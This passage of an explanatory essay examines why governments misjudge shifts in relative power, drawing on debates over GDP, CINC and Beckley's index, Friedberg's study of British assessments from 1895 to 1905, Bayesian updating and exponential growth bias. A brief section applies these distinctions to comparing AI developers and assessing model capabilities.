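# Why governments and institutions misjudge shifts in relative capability

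## What counts as misjudging a shift in relative capability?

Relative capability is what one actor can do compared with another. Governments track it because it affects which rivals they can deter, which allies they can protect and how much they need to spend. They often misjudge it. Some leaders notice late that a rival is gaining on them, while others believe a rival has a lead that does not exist. The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) opens her study of the balance of power with past American worries, from the Soviet "missile gap" to "Japan as Number One".

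These errors matter because leaders act on the balance they perceive. Christopher Layne, a scholar of international relations, writes that war becomes more likely when two rival powers both misread the balance between them. He makes this argument in his introduction to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of a book on American primacy.

To show that a leader misjudged a shift in relative capability, we need to know what the leader was trying to judge and what they could have known at the time, not just that their forecast failed.

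### Growing and falling behind at the same time

Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former State Department and Pentagon official, separated two meanings of "decline" in The Korea Times (2011). Absolute decline is decay, or the loss of the ability to use one's own resources effectively. Relative decline happens when other states' resources become greater or those states use them more effectively. A country can therefore decline relative to others without decaying. Nye's example, which he used again in IAI's *The myth of American decline*, is the seventeenth-century Netherlands, which flourished at home while Britain surpassed it in naval power.

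Suppose a leading country produces 100 units a year and grows by 2% annually, while a rival produces 50 and grows by 5%.

| Year | Leader | Rival | Gap | Rival as share of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 121.9 | 81.4 | 40.5 | 67% |
| 20 | 148.6 | 132.7 | 15.9 | 89% |
| 24 | 160.8 | 161.3 | −0.4 | 100% |

If a leader's production starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, and a rival's starts at 50 and grows 5% a year, the rival draws level when 100 × 1.02^t = 50 × 1.05^t. This gives t = ln 2 / ln(1.05/1.02), or about 23.9 years. The leader's production grows in every one of those years, so an official who looked only at domestic production would see no sign that the rival was catching up.

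Even an official who watches both countries may struggle to see the shift at first. In the first year the gap shrinks only from 50 to 49.5, a change that an ordinary revision of the statistics could hide. If the rival starts at 30 instead of 50, the gap actually widens for about ten years, from 70 to 73, while the rival climbs from 30% to 40% of the leader's output. Officials could then correctly report either a growing lead, if they track the gap, or a shrinking one, if they track the ratio.

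The date of the crossing is also sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If the rival starts at 50 again but grows at 4%, the crossing comes after about 36 years, and at 6% it comes after 18. Disagreements of one percentage point about a foreign country's growth are not unusual, and a difference of that size is enough to move the problem from this generation of ministers to the next.

### Resources are easier to count than power

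The example treats output as if it were capability. Real assessments make a similar simplification because power itself is hard to observe. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, Kitchen (2026) treats power as a capacity, meaning the opportunity to prevail over resistance within a particular relationship. He describes two ways of overlooking this.

One mistake is to confuse power with its successful exercise. The United States failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, but few people would conclude that it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. The other mistake is to confuse power with the resources that produce it. Kitchen compares these resources to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and how drunk they get depends on the drinker and the company. Similarly, an analyst can count soldiers and money, but can only estimate what they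 are likely to achieve against a given opponent.

In practice, states with superior resources often fail to get the outcomes they want. Nye cites studies finding that, during the period of supposed American hegemony, only a fifth of American attempts to compel change by military threat succeeded, and economic sanctions worked in half of all cases. Kitchen adds that even decision-makers who judge their position about right regularly misperceive what they can do with it. They assume that their capabilities will produce the expected effects and underestimate the opponent's will and capacity to innovate, errors that even an accurate count of resources would not reveal.

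### The choice of indicator can reverse the ranking

Nobody can observe power directly, so institutions rely on indicators, which are numbers that stand for capability. The most common are gross measures, which add up what a country has or makes, such as gross domestic product (GDP) and the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). CINC, from the academic Correlates of War project, averages a state's share of six world totals: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

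Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that gross measures of power are misleading because they leave out costs. A country of a billion people produces a lot, but it also has to feed, police and protect them. He proposes subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets and comparing what remains, which he roughly approximates by multiplying GDP by GDP per head.

Multiplying GDP by GDP per head, as Beckley's index does, makes a large difference. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 20, but one has a population of 1 and the other a population of 4. Their GDPs per head are 20 and 5, so they score 400 and 100 on the index. The more populous country would need twice the other's GDP to match its score.

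China and the United States are close to this case, since China has roughly four times as many people. In 2014, as Layne recounts in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, the International Monetary Fund announced that China's GDP had passed America's at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. China has also ranked ahead on CINC. But the United States leads by a wide margin on Beckley's index, and he holds that the trends mostly favour it. An adviser in 2018 could have cited a published measure to support either the claim that China had already overtaken the United States or the claim that no rival was near.

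Both measures are open to objection. In a critique summarised by the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Phil Arena argues that CINC gives too much weight to raw materials and makes no adjustment for the quality of armed forces. He also writes that few if any observers would accept its ranking of China above the United States. His point about quality is a good one. The appeal to what observers would accept is weaker, at least for anyone studying misjudgement, because an analyst who discards every indicator that contradicts observers' impressions can never find that those impressions were wrong.

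Beckley's index has its own gaps. Emma Ashford, one of the roundtable's reviewers, thinks it is a better rough guide than GDP or CINC, but she points out that it omits investment flows, human capital and security costs, which Beckley himself treats as important. She also finds his accounting uneven. His figures for American security spending exclude a special fund for overseas wars and the National Guard costs that states pay, while his figures for China include domestic security. Another post on Duck of Minerva argues against using income per head at all, because low incomes may make it cheaper to develop, build and field military forces.

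One response is to use both gross and net indicators. The US National Defense University did this in a 2020 volume (NDU Press) and found that China's rise towards parity would take longer than some feared.

Lind thinks parity is the wrong test. She tests the common metrics against an agreed list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990, and works out how much of each a state needed to qualify. Great powers often had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP. The Soviet Union had about 44% of America's GDP at its peak, and still sustained a rivalry that absorbed American diplomatic and military effort for decades. Joshua Shifrinson uses the same case against Beckley in the roundtable, though he puts the Soviet share at no more than 40%. He argues that if an inefficient economy of that size could compete with the United States, a large American lead in net resources does not guarantee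 that America has no peer.

This seems right. The rival in the growth example, which starts at 50, is already stronger relative to the leader than the Soviet Union was at its height. A government that waits for the crossing in year 24 before taking the rival seriously is waiting for the wrong event. Beckley and Lind reach opposite conclusions about whether the United States has an equal, but much of their dispute is over whether to ask who has more or who has enough to compete.

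### Kitchen's warnings about proxies and dashboards

Kitchen would be uneasy with both answers. In his view, different kinds of power have no common unit and a state cannot easily convert one into another, so any single score for "national power" rests on arbitrary choices about what to count and how to weight it. Scholars built indices such as CINC to explain broad patterns in the behaviour of major powers over long periods. He says it is a category mistake to use them to predict whether a state can impose its will. Lind partly addresses this objection by checking her metrics against history, but a resource that counted in one contest may still be useless in another.

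His warnings about particular proxies are more concrete. Military spending measures inputs, so cost overruns, rising veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement raise it without adding to a country's strength. Current spending also misses equipment bought in earlier years. GDP estimates depend on sampling methods, and changing those methods can shift the total abruptly. When Nigeria's statisticians updated the basis of their estimates in 2014, the country's GDP rose by 89% overnight, but nobody thought it had become almost twice as powerful. Because GDP enters Beckley's index twice, the revision would have raised Nigeria's score to about 3.6 times its earlier level, with the population unchanged.

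Kitchen also worries that dashboards, which combine weighted proxies into one display, give a false impression of clarity. Officials who use them repeatedly may come to treat a better score as the aim of policy. He compares this to a fitness tracker that turns the goal of being healthy into a daily count of steps. Robert McNamara's Pentagon did something similar in Vietnam with enemy body counts and kill ratios.

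Kitchen wants analysts to keep using numbers, but to work one domain at a time, explain how what they count should produce an advantage, and test that explanation with war games and other simulations. He also wants them to ask whether advantage in the domain depends on rank, the size of the gap or closeness to the leading edge, since a country that ranks second may be nearly level with the first or far behind it.

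### Error, hindsight and inaction

With indicators this unreliable, many honest assessments will turn out wrong. An assessment counts as a misjudgement only if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time.

In the example of the leader and its rival, suppose an official in year 0 sees that the rival has grown at 5% for a decade, with no sign of trouble, and forecasts a crossing in about 24 years. If the rival's banks then fail and its growth drops to 1%, the forecast is wrong, but the official did not misjudge the evidence. A second official who ignored the growth figures and insisted that foreigners could never catch up would turn out to be right, but would still have misjudged the evidence. The standard also covers confidence. If the evidence supported any growth rate from 4% to 6%, an official who promised a crossing in exactly 24 years claimed more precision than the evidence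 allowed.

Institutions do not know things the way a person does, because one part can hold evidence that another never sees. If the treasury held evidence that no admiral saw while the admiralty drew up its plans, that evidence was still available to the government, and the institution failed by not bringing it together. Evidence that a rival successfully concealed does not count as available. Aaron Friedberg's study of Britain around 1900 is largely about assessment divided in this way.

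Critics often describe three different failures as blindness. A government may not see the shift because nobody collected or compared the figures. It may see the figures but not believe them, as when a minister decides that the rival's statistics are inflated or that its growth cannot last. Or it may believe the figures but not act. Archives can help distinguish these failures, since the first may leave no report, the second a report with a sceptical note attached, and the third a report that ministers endorsed but left out of the budget.

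A government that accepts an accurate assessment of a shift but does not act on it has not misjudged the shift, and it may not have made a mistake at all. If it expects a rival to pass it in 24 years, it might sensibly seek good relations instead of paying for an arms race. Critics who dislike that policy would need separate evidence that the government misread the balance. But ministers can easily endorse a gloomy report without believing it. When they endorse one and change nothing, the documents do not always show whether they disbelieved it or weighed the consequences of acting and decided against it.

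Overestimates need the same treatment. Officials can find a trend in noise or believe a thin report because it confirms their fears. They can also build up their forces as insurance against a rival they do not think is ahead, because being wrong would do so much harm. That buildup may be wasteful, but it does not prove that anyone overrated the rival.

### Three comparisons in AI

In these works, Nye, Beckley, Lind and Kitchen write about states, so applying their distinctions to judgements about AI is an inference. It also requires some care about who or what is being compared.

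Comparisons between states, such as whether China is gaining on the United States in AI, are closest to the older debate and share its problems. Chips, researchers and spending are resources, and what a government can do with them is a separate matter. Lind's question applies here as well as Beckley's, because a state may not need the best models to compete.

Comparisons between developers usually concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Kitchen's distinction between rank and distance is useful here. A company can stay in fifth place for a year while its distance from the leader shrinks from many months to a few weeks, and a ranking would show no change.

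The remaining comparison is between what AI systems can do and what their assessors think they can do. It has the same gap between indicator and capability, though it is not a contest between two actors. Assessors rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models, and on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Like GDP, both measures are proxies for capability.

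An error in this last comparison need not affect the other two. If assessors underrate every model by the same amount, they will still rank the developers correctly, and they may take the correct ranking as a sign that their tests work. But they will be wrong about what each model can do, which they need to know to decide whether a safeguard is strong enough. If instead a developer tests its own models thoroughly and judges its competitors' models from public scores, the errors no longer cancel, and it can also misjudge its own position in the race.

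## What did British leaders see and miss between 1895 and 1905?

Around 1900 Britain had the world's largest navy and an empire containing a quarter of the world's population. It was richer than it had been forty years earlier, but other countries were growing faster. Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, used this period to study how a government learns that its country is falling behind others. He first published his findings in two 1987 articles, *Britain and the Experience of Relative Decline, 1895–1905* and *Britain faces the burdens of empire*, the second of which deals with the public finances. His book, *The Weary Titan*, followed a year later and takes its title from a phrase that Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, used to describe Britain.

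### How far Britain had slipped

The economic historian Paul Bairoch later estimated each country's share of world manufacturing:

| | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| Germany | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| United States | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |

If the shares moved in straight lines between these dates, the United States passed Britain in about 1892 and Germany did so in about 1911. A minister who said in 1900 that Germany's industry was still smaller than Britain's was therefore right.

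Other measures give different dates for Britain's relative decline. The political scientist Rosecrance writes in *Why England Slipped* (1987) that Britain made twice as much steel as Germany in 1870 and half as much in 1913. Britain's share of world trade fell from about a quarter in the late 1870s to 14% in 1913. Britain was behind in labour productivity much earlier. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* puts American industrial productivity 50% above Britain's in 1870, when Britain still led the world in total output, and about 100% above it by 1914.

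Ministers in 1900 worked from whatever figures their departments happened to collect, because governments did not yet publish estimates of national output and nobody had the figures in Bairoch's table.

### Two models of how leaders notice decline

Many theorists of international relations hold that states respond to changes in the balance of power, but few explain how leaders learn of those changes. In *The Weary Titan* (1988), Friedberg finds two unstated answers in their work.

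In what Friedberg calls the calculative model, leaders treat power as a stock of things they can count. A government keeps running totals of its own and its rivals' ships, soldiers, revenue and trade, and compares them. One theorist he quotes thought this should be much like estimating a firm's market share. If so, leaders will notice a shift soon after it starts and adjust their policy gradually.

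In the perceptual model, leaders form pictures of their own and other countries from past wars and similar experiences, and they explain away news that does not fit. Friedberg quotes the English statesman Lord Bolingbroke, who thought that people on both sides of a shifting balance misjudge it. Some do not fear a growing power, while others "continue to dread a power no longer able to hurt them". Scholars who favour this model disagree about what changes a leader's mind. Robert Jervis pointed to sudden events, whereas Karl Deutsch and Richard Merritt thought that a new generation often had to replace the old one. In either case, policy would stay the same for years and then change suddenly.

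Policy would change almost smoothly over time under the calculative model and in steps under the perceptual one. Friedberg found that British policy followed neither pattern.

Separate departments assessed trade, taxes, ships and troops, so officials debated each subject separately and never debated British power as a whole. In each debate they mixed calculation with belief and relied on a few simple indicators that sometimes misled them. Assessments began to change when middle- and upper-level officials, whom Friedberg calls "change agents", came to doubt the prevailing view. These officials won a wide hearing only during intense crises, so alarm about military weakness could spread well before alarm about industry. Even when officials agreed on a problem, the government sometimes lacked the political strength to act on it.

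Friedberg admits that he judges British leaders by later events they could not have foreseen, so some of his verdicts should be reexamined.

### Industry and the dispute over export figures

Debates about British industry usually focused on the value of exports, because customs officers recorded it every year. In May 1903 Chamberlain called for tariffs on foreign goods, with preference for goods from the empire. He pointed out that exports in 1902 were barely higher than in 1872, although the population had grown considerably. Free traders answered that 1872 was a boom year with unusually high prices, and that export growth looked much stronger from a different starting year.

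The value of exports is their price multiplied by the quantity sold. If a country sells 100 units at £3 each and, thirty years later, 150 units at £2 each, it earns £300 both times. A minister who looked only at the value would see thirty years of stagnation, even though the country was selling 50% more goods.

When prices rise, the value of trade can make a country's performance look better than it is. In his 1901 budget speech (Hansard, *The Budget Statement*), the Chancellor, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, warned MPs that the recent growth in foreign trade was "an increase in value rather than in volume". It came mainly from very high prices for certain goods. The Treasury understood this weakness in the measure two years before the country began to argue over it.

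Even a trade series adjusted for prices would have left out a lot. Britain imported more goods than it exported throughout the nineteenth century, as Rosecrance notes, and covered the difference with income from shipping, insurance, finance and foreign investments, so a trade deficit was not by itself a sign of trouble. Export totals also did not show that Britain's customers were changing. Europe's share of British exports fell from 42% in 1872 to 35% in 1912, while sales to Africa, Asia, Australasia and Latin America rose. British firms were keeping up their totals partly by moving to markets where they did not yet face strong German and American competition.

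Rosecrance's most worrying figures concern investment. In the decade before 1914, Britain invested about 8.7% of its national product at home and more than 5% abroad. Germany and the United States each invested more than 20% at home.

Rosecrance believes that few people at the time asked what had gone wrong. By contrast, the historian Paul Kennedy, who reviewed Friedberg's book for The New York Review of Books in 1989, describes commission after commission looking into lost markets, poor technical education and weak investment, and a "national efficiency" movement pressing for reform. Kennedy's account fits better with the tariff campaign, which nearly split the Conservative party.

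The campaign failed. Governments adopted some piecemeal measures, but Britain kept free trade, and the Liberals won a landslide in 1906 (*Britain 1900–57*). In Kennedy's account, most people were comfortable and saw little reason to change. Since every country was growing, they were not sure it mattered that Germany and the United States were growing twice as fast.

A voter who reasoned like this understood relative decline and decided to accept it. It is also unclear how much a better policy could have achieved. Prospect's *Myths of decline* criticises writers who assume that British failures, especially in science and technology, caused the country's relative decline. As larger countries industrialised, Britain's share of world output would have fallen to some extent even with excellent managers and schools. The clearest mistake in the tariff debate was a narrower one that both sides made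 when they argued over an export series that could not settle the question.

### Public finance and the limits of taxation

Defence spending was rising quickly. In a Commons debate in May 1904, an MP put the cost of imperial defence at £88 million for 1904–5, up from £33 million in 1891 (Hansard, 1904). That is an increase of nearly 8% a year. The MP feared that the heavy taxes needed to pay for it would leave people with less to spend and so damage trade.

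Much of the financial pressure came from the Boer War of 1899–1902, which cost far more than ministers had expected. Chancellors of both parties believed in balanced budgets, low taxes and a small state. They judged the strain on the country by the budget and the income tax rate, and on those measures Britain seemed close to its limit. Income tax reached 1s 3d in the pound (6.25%) in 1902, almost double the prewar rate.

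Friedberg rejects the conclusion that Britain had reached its financial limits. The figure that best supports him comes from Kennedy, who puts the government's share of gross national product below 10%. Ministers had no national accounts, which partly excuses them, but they did have old tax rates. During the Crimean War in the 1850s, the income tax had reached 1s 4d, slightly above the Boer War peak, and the economy had withstood it. An official could have used that precedent to question the supposed limit without the benefit of hindsight.

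Kennedy reports that, with rare exceptions, British political leaders showed little imagination about how much new taxes could raise. They looked for savings instead, and this shaped their plans for the navy.

In 1909 the Liberal Chancellor, David Lloyd George, found more revenue. Murray (2009) describes his "People's Budget" as a landmark in the making of the modern graduated income tax, which takes a larger share from people with higher incomes. The House of Lords at first rejected the budget, and the constitutional crisis that followed led to the Parliament Act of 1911, which abolished the Lords' absolute veto.

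Lloyd George's success supports Friedberg's view that Britain could afford to pay more. But the crisis complicates his verdict, because a Conservative Chancellor who proposed similar taxes in 1903 would probably have faced a revolt in his own party. The Treasury may therefore have been right about what the government's supporters would accept, even though it underestimated what the country could afford.

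### Sea power and the two-power standard

From around 1890 British governments aimed to keep a navy equal to the next two largest navies combined, a target known as the two-power standard. Ministers could explain it to Parliament, and it suited the danger of the time, because France and Russia had large fleets and became allies in the early 1890s.

The wider naval balance was moving against Britain. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), Kennedy counts 38 British battleships in 1883 and 40 in all other navies combined. By 1897 Britain had 62 and the others had 96. The British fleet had grown by more than half, but its share of the world's battleships had fallen from 49% to 39%.

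An official who followed only the two-power standard could easily miss the growth of smaller navies. If Britain has 60 battleships and its two nearest rivals have 30 each, it meets the standard exactly. If three more countries then build 15 each, it still meets the standard. But there are now 105 foreign battleships instead of 60, and the Royal Navy has to cover more oceans with the same number of ships.

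The United States, Japan and Germany were building modern fleets during this period. Germany committed itself to a battle fleet in Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz's Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900, which Sandhaus describes as a threat to Britain's traditional superiority. Kennedy writes that British planners agonised over how many places they might have to operate in, from the Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf to the South China Sea and the coasts of Central America.

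British leaders chose to concentrate their ships. Around 1900 the government decided that war with the United States was unthinkable, which allowed it to accept American supremacy in American waters. It formed an alliance with Japan in 1902 and later brought battle fleets home to the North Sea to face Germany.

Friedberg asks why ministers surrendered worldwide supremacy "with so little anguish". The two-power standard may be part of the answer. Britain could keep meeting it while losing control of distant seas, especially if officials left out the friendly American fleet, so the fleet count did not look like a defeat in any single year.

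Still, the withdrawal itself is hard to call a misjudgement. Ministers expected the United States to remain friendly and Japan useful, and they moved their ships where the danger was growing. Some of the people in charge also distrusted battleship counts. Andreas Rose, in *Between Empire and Continent*, lists Lord Selborne, the strategist Julian Corbett and the First Sea Lord, John Fisher, among the critics of a school of thought that emphasised capital ships, tonnage and decisive battles.

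### Land power and the defence of India

The army's main planning problem was how to defend India against Russia. Staff officers estimated how many soldiers Russia could carry by rail toward Afghanistan and keep supplied, and how many reinforcements India would need to stop them. Ministers discussed these estimates at length in the new Committee of Imperial Defence. As Russia extended its railways in Central Asia, the estimates grew, and Lord Kitchener, who commanded the army in India, asked for more men.

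Rail capacity was a sensible measure for a war on the Indian frontier, but it was little help in judging what Britain would need for a war in Europe. Friedberg thinks, and Kennedy agrees, that leaders refused to consider that problem realistically despite clear warnings. The government moved its fleets to meet the German threat but never properly faced what it would take on land to stop Germany from dominating the continent in an age of mass, industrialised warfare.

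Field Marshal Lord Roberts, who had commanded British forces in South Africa, was one of the dissenters. He campaigned for compulsory military training, and the conditions he saw in the inner cities alarmed him so much that he came to believe social reform had to come before any thorough system of national defence.

The government rejected conscription and reduced the danger to India through diplomacy, extending the Japanese alliance to cover India in 1905 and signing a convention with Russia in 1907. But as late as August 1914, the highest levels of government were still debating whether to send troops to the continent or keep them at home to maintain order, according to Timothy McKeown's *The foreign policy of a declining power* (1991), which cites the historian Keith Wilson.

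Britain's planners could also be too fearful. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reviews historian David Morgan-Owen's work on British fears of invasion in this period. Concern for the safety of the home islands grew until the navy's main role in a future war was to protect the south and east coasts, with most of the fleet in the English Channel and the North Sea. Morgan-Owen blames political leaders for this, and the reviewer thinks that anxiety clouded their judgement. Guarding against an invasion may still have been worthwhile, even though none came.

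### Did Britain really decline?

In 1991 the historians Keith Neilson (in "Greatly Exaggerated") and Gordon Martel challenged the idea that Britain was a declining power before 1914. Both objected to equating industrial output with power. Britain still had the leading navy in 1914 and, by Rosecrance's figures, owned 41% of the world's foreign investment.

This is a good reply to the view that Britain was weak by 1900, but a weaker reply to Friedberg, whose argument requires only that Britain's advantages were shrinking.

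Neilson and Wilson also argue that historians interpret the period in light of the later war with Germany. In Rose's summary, they hold that London sought agreements with France and Russia mainly to secure the empire rather than to contain Germany. Neilson criticises other historians for neglecting the Russian threat on India's north-western frontier. If he is right, the officers who spent their time studying Russian railways were focused on the enemy they had most reason to fear.

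Rose accepts part of this, but he thinks Neilson overlooks the hostility to Germany that was growing in Britain at the same time. He argues that decision makers saw imperial and continental dangers as parts of the same problem. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned in 1901 that real sympathy between Russia and England would put the other great powers in a very inferior position. He could see how a bargain over Asia might upset Europe, which suggests that leaders sometimes connected questions their departments treated separately. Friedberg partly allows for this, saying that nobody treated the four kinds of power in complete isolation.

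Rose challenges Friedberg more directly on the navy. Drawing on the historians Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, he calls the two-power standard "over-rated" and describes it as a way to placate Parliament. He argues that the Admiralty really sought supremacy over all modern fleets, above all the French and American ones, through quality and mobility. For instance, it made Gibraltar a major station because ships there were thirty hours' steaming from the North Sea. Rose also finds that naval and military experts assessed the German fleet quite differently from the newspapers and novelists who were frightening the public with it.

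If Rose is right, Friedberg may have mistaken the two-power standard, an argument for funding, for a method of assessment. The standard could still do harm, because Parliament voted the money. An admiral who had won his budget by citing it would struggle to ask for more in a year when the navy already met it. To settle the question, historians would need to find cases in which the standard conflicted with the Admiralty's private estimates, and see which the planners followed.

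### Can a case study show that leaders learned too slowly?

More generally, McKeown doubts that a case study like Friedberg's can show that officials updated their beliefs too slowly or too fast by the standard of Bayes' rule, which gives the correct adjustment for each new piece of evidence. Psychologists have compared people's revisions with the rule, and a well-designed experiment can show that people depart from it.

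Imagine an official in 1890 who thinks British industry is nine times as likely to be holding its own as falling behind. Each year's trade figures are ambiguous, but they are 1.2 times as probable if industry is falling behind than if it is holding its own. The official should then multiply the odds of decline by 1.2 every year, and will need 13 years to conclude that decline is more likely. With clearer figures, twice as probable under decline, 4 years would be enough. An official who concluded this only in 1903 might have been stubborn, or might have reasoned well from poor data. A historian cannot tell which without knowing how confident the official was at the start and how much each year's figures should have counted.

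McKeown also questions the evidence that beliefs about other countries rarely change. Deutsch and Merritt acknowledged that their findings on public opinion were far from definitive. Other scholars found that leaders' images of foreign countries barely changed during a crisis, but this does not rule out larger changes over many years.

He also thinks Friedberg could have made more of how flexible official rules are. Friedberg sometimes treats the two-power standard as a rule that officials stretched, but draws no general conclusion from this. By 1914 the government had replaced the standard with a 60% lead over the German fleet in capital ships. Officials who can redefine an indicator in this way may change it to fit their view of the danger as often as they use it to form that view.

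On tariffs, McKeown points to a problem that voting theorists call cycling. One majority might prefer a tariff on manufactures to free trade, another might prefer a tariff on food to a tariff on manufactures, and a third might prefer free trade to a tariff on food. Whatever the government proposed, some majority would prefer something else. McKeown cites some evidence that people involved in tariff reform saw their situation this way. A cabinet in that position could agree that industry was losing ground and still be unable to pass a remedy.

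### Doran on turning points

In *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, the international relations theorist Charles Doran rejects the choice between calculation and perception, arguing that leaders use both to form a sense of the long-term trend. In about 1908, Britain and Germany each needed some idea of how many Dreadnoughts, the new type of battleship, the other had in order to plan a naval strategy. But those numbers meant little without a judgement about how a battle would go. Doran's argument does not work as a criticism of Friedberg, who describes the two models to show that neither is adequate and also finds that officials combined them.

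Doran's own theory is more interesting. He measures relative power as a state's share of the total capability of all the major powers. The share rises when the state grows faster than the average for the whole system, but the state's own growth is part of that average. For small changes:

change in share per year ≈ share × (own growth rate − average growth rate)

If one state's economy grows at 5% a year and all the others grow at 2%, average growth is 2.6% when the fast-growing state has a fifth of total output, and its share rises by about half a percentage point a year. When it has half of total output, the average is 3.5% and its share rises by about 0.75 points a year. At four-fifths, the average is 4.4% and the gain falls back to about half a point. The state's share rises faster and then more slowly, even though no economy's growth rate has changed. If a faster-growing rival later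 becomes large enough to pull the average above 5%, the state's share will fall even though its economy still grows at 5%.

Doran thinks leaders usually assume the recent trend will continue in a straight line, and that they are usually right to. They go wrong at turning points, which nobody can predict, and the planners who look furthest ahead make the largest errors. On this account, leaders can misjudge the future even when they are unprejudiced and information is fully shared.

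Doran uses the theory to explain the First World War. Germany's relative power peaked in the decade before 1914, while its leaders still expected a larger role in the world. Britain's had been declining for decades, and the only change was that the decline began to slow, a stage he associates with "hopes and illusions of the second wind".

Doran's theory fits Germany better than Britain. If Britain had been losing ground for decades, its leaders could have predicted further decline by extending the past trend, and the theory does not explain why some of them failed to do so. Bairoch's estimates do not show the turning points either. Germany's share of world manufacturing was higher in 1913 than in 1900. Britain's fell by about 0.22 percentage points a year before 1900 and 0.38 afterwards, so its decline was speeding up. These estimates do not contradict Doran, because his idea of capability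 is broader than factory output. But the date of a turning point depends on the indicator, and British officials could not agree on one.

### Where the objections leave Friedberg

The Treasury was mistaken about taxation. The revisionists' arguments about naval strategy and the Russian threat do not address that mistake, and McKeown's doubts about the speed of learning do not explain it away. On naval policy, Friedberg's critics are more convincing, because ministers seem to have known roughly what they were giving up. The question about land power is still open, and depends on how dangerous Russia looked in 1900 compared with Germany and how much warning of a European war the War Office had.

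This uneven record supports part of Friedberg's argument. If British leaders had been generally complacent, they should have been complacent about the navy too, and leaders who were good at counting should have noticed that the country could pay more tax. His account can accommodate both results because it has each department working from its own numbers and making its own mistakes. An account that flexible is also hard to refute with a single case, and he says it needs testing against other cases. He chose a period when the decline was real and people argued about it openly, and he notes that governments that wrongly feared decline would need a separate study.

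## Why do people who watch the evidence still change their minds late?

British departments overlooked some shifts because each followed only its own figures. But an official who sees all the figures can still be slow to accept them. People tend to hold on to what they already believe, misjudge compound growth, reconsider only after a shock, and resist estimates that would harm their interests.

### Old beliefs and new evidence

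In the best-known account of how leaders keep an outdated picture of another country, Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that they take all but the clearest evidence as confirmation of what they already think. Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, apply his argument to estimates of power. A leader who believes a rival is weak may follow news of its poor navy but pay little attention to its growing industry, and so rarely see the evidence that would change the estimate.

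They connect this habit to anchoring, which psychologists have studied by suggesting a number to people and then asking them to estimate some quantity. People adjust the suggested number only until it seems plausible, so their answers end up too close to it, even if it was implausible or irrelevant. Last year's estimate of a rival's strength could affect this year's in the same way.

Keeping an old belief is often reasonable. Someone with good grounds for a belief, like the imagined official of 1890, may need to see a lot of weak evidence before giving it up. An official who abandoned a well-supported belief after every contrary report would be wrong more often.

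People who watch the evidence change their minds late because they treat weak evidence as no evidence. Jervis observed that people revise their beliefs more when contrary information arrives in a large batch than when they consider it a little at a time. Under Bayes' rule, the timing should make no difference. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is catching up. Ten independent reports, each 1.3 times as likely if the rival is catching up as if it isn't, should raise the estimate to about 60%, whether they arrive over ten years or in one morning. An official who dismisses each report as too weak to matter will still be at 10% after the tenth.

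This suggests a partial answer to McKeown, who doubted that historians could tell whether officials had learned too slowly. Historians could compare a case in which evidence reached officials gradually with one in which similar evidence arrived all at once. If officials changed their minds only in the second case, something other than the strength of the evidence was affecting them. It would be hard, though, to find two cases in which the evidence was equally good.

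### Compound growth

When a quantity grows by a fixed percentage each year, each increase is larger than the last. People tend to underestimate the result, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In one task from Wagenaar and Sagaria's classic 1975 experiments, people saw a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and predicted by intuition what it would be five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is about 22,000.

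*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) summarises the results with a simple model. A series that follows y = e^(bx) multiplies by e^b at each step, but people continued it as though it multiplied by αe^(βb), where α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2. They assumed steady growth but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 would multiply the pollution index by only 1.22 each year and predict about 400.

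As the title of the 1978 paper indicates, a longer series did not improve the predictions. But Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when the numbers decreased, and about a quarter of those who saw the decreasing numbers as figures gave statistically correct answers.

The coronavirus pandemic allowed psychologists to study the bias with a real threat. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated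 the growth over the period by 45.7%.

In the second study, the researchers told half the participants that many people wrongly assume cases rise by the same number each day, and that American cases were doubling every three days. This reduced the error but did not remove it. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Half first wrote down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their final predictions were 173% higher than those of people who estimated only day 15. Both kinds of help also increased support for social distancing.

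These results are more encouraging than those of earlier studies, in which instruction mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to learn because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. If so, instruction may do less for an official studying a foreign country's steel output.

National economies also grow far more slowly than epidemics, so a straight line approximates their growth better. The rival in the earlier example, which produces 50 and grows at 5% a year, produces 81 after ten years. A straight line drawn from its first-year growth gives 75, which is not a large error.

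But the date at which the rival draws level is much more sensitive. An official who extends both countries' first-year increases in straight lines will expect the gap of 50 to close by half a unit a year, and the rival to draw level in year 100 instead of year 24. An official who redraws the lines in year 10 will expect the crossing in about year 35, and one who redraws them in year 20 will get the date almost right, with four years left to prepare. Each forecast is better than the last, but the government has lost most of its warning time before it gets an accurate one.

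### How Europe rated Russia before and after its defeat by Japan

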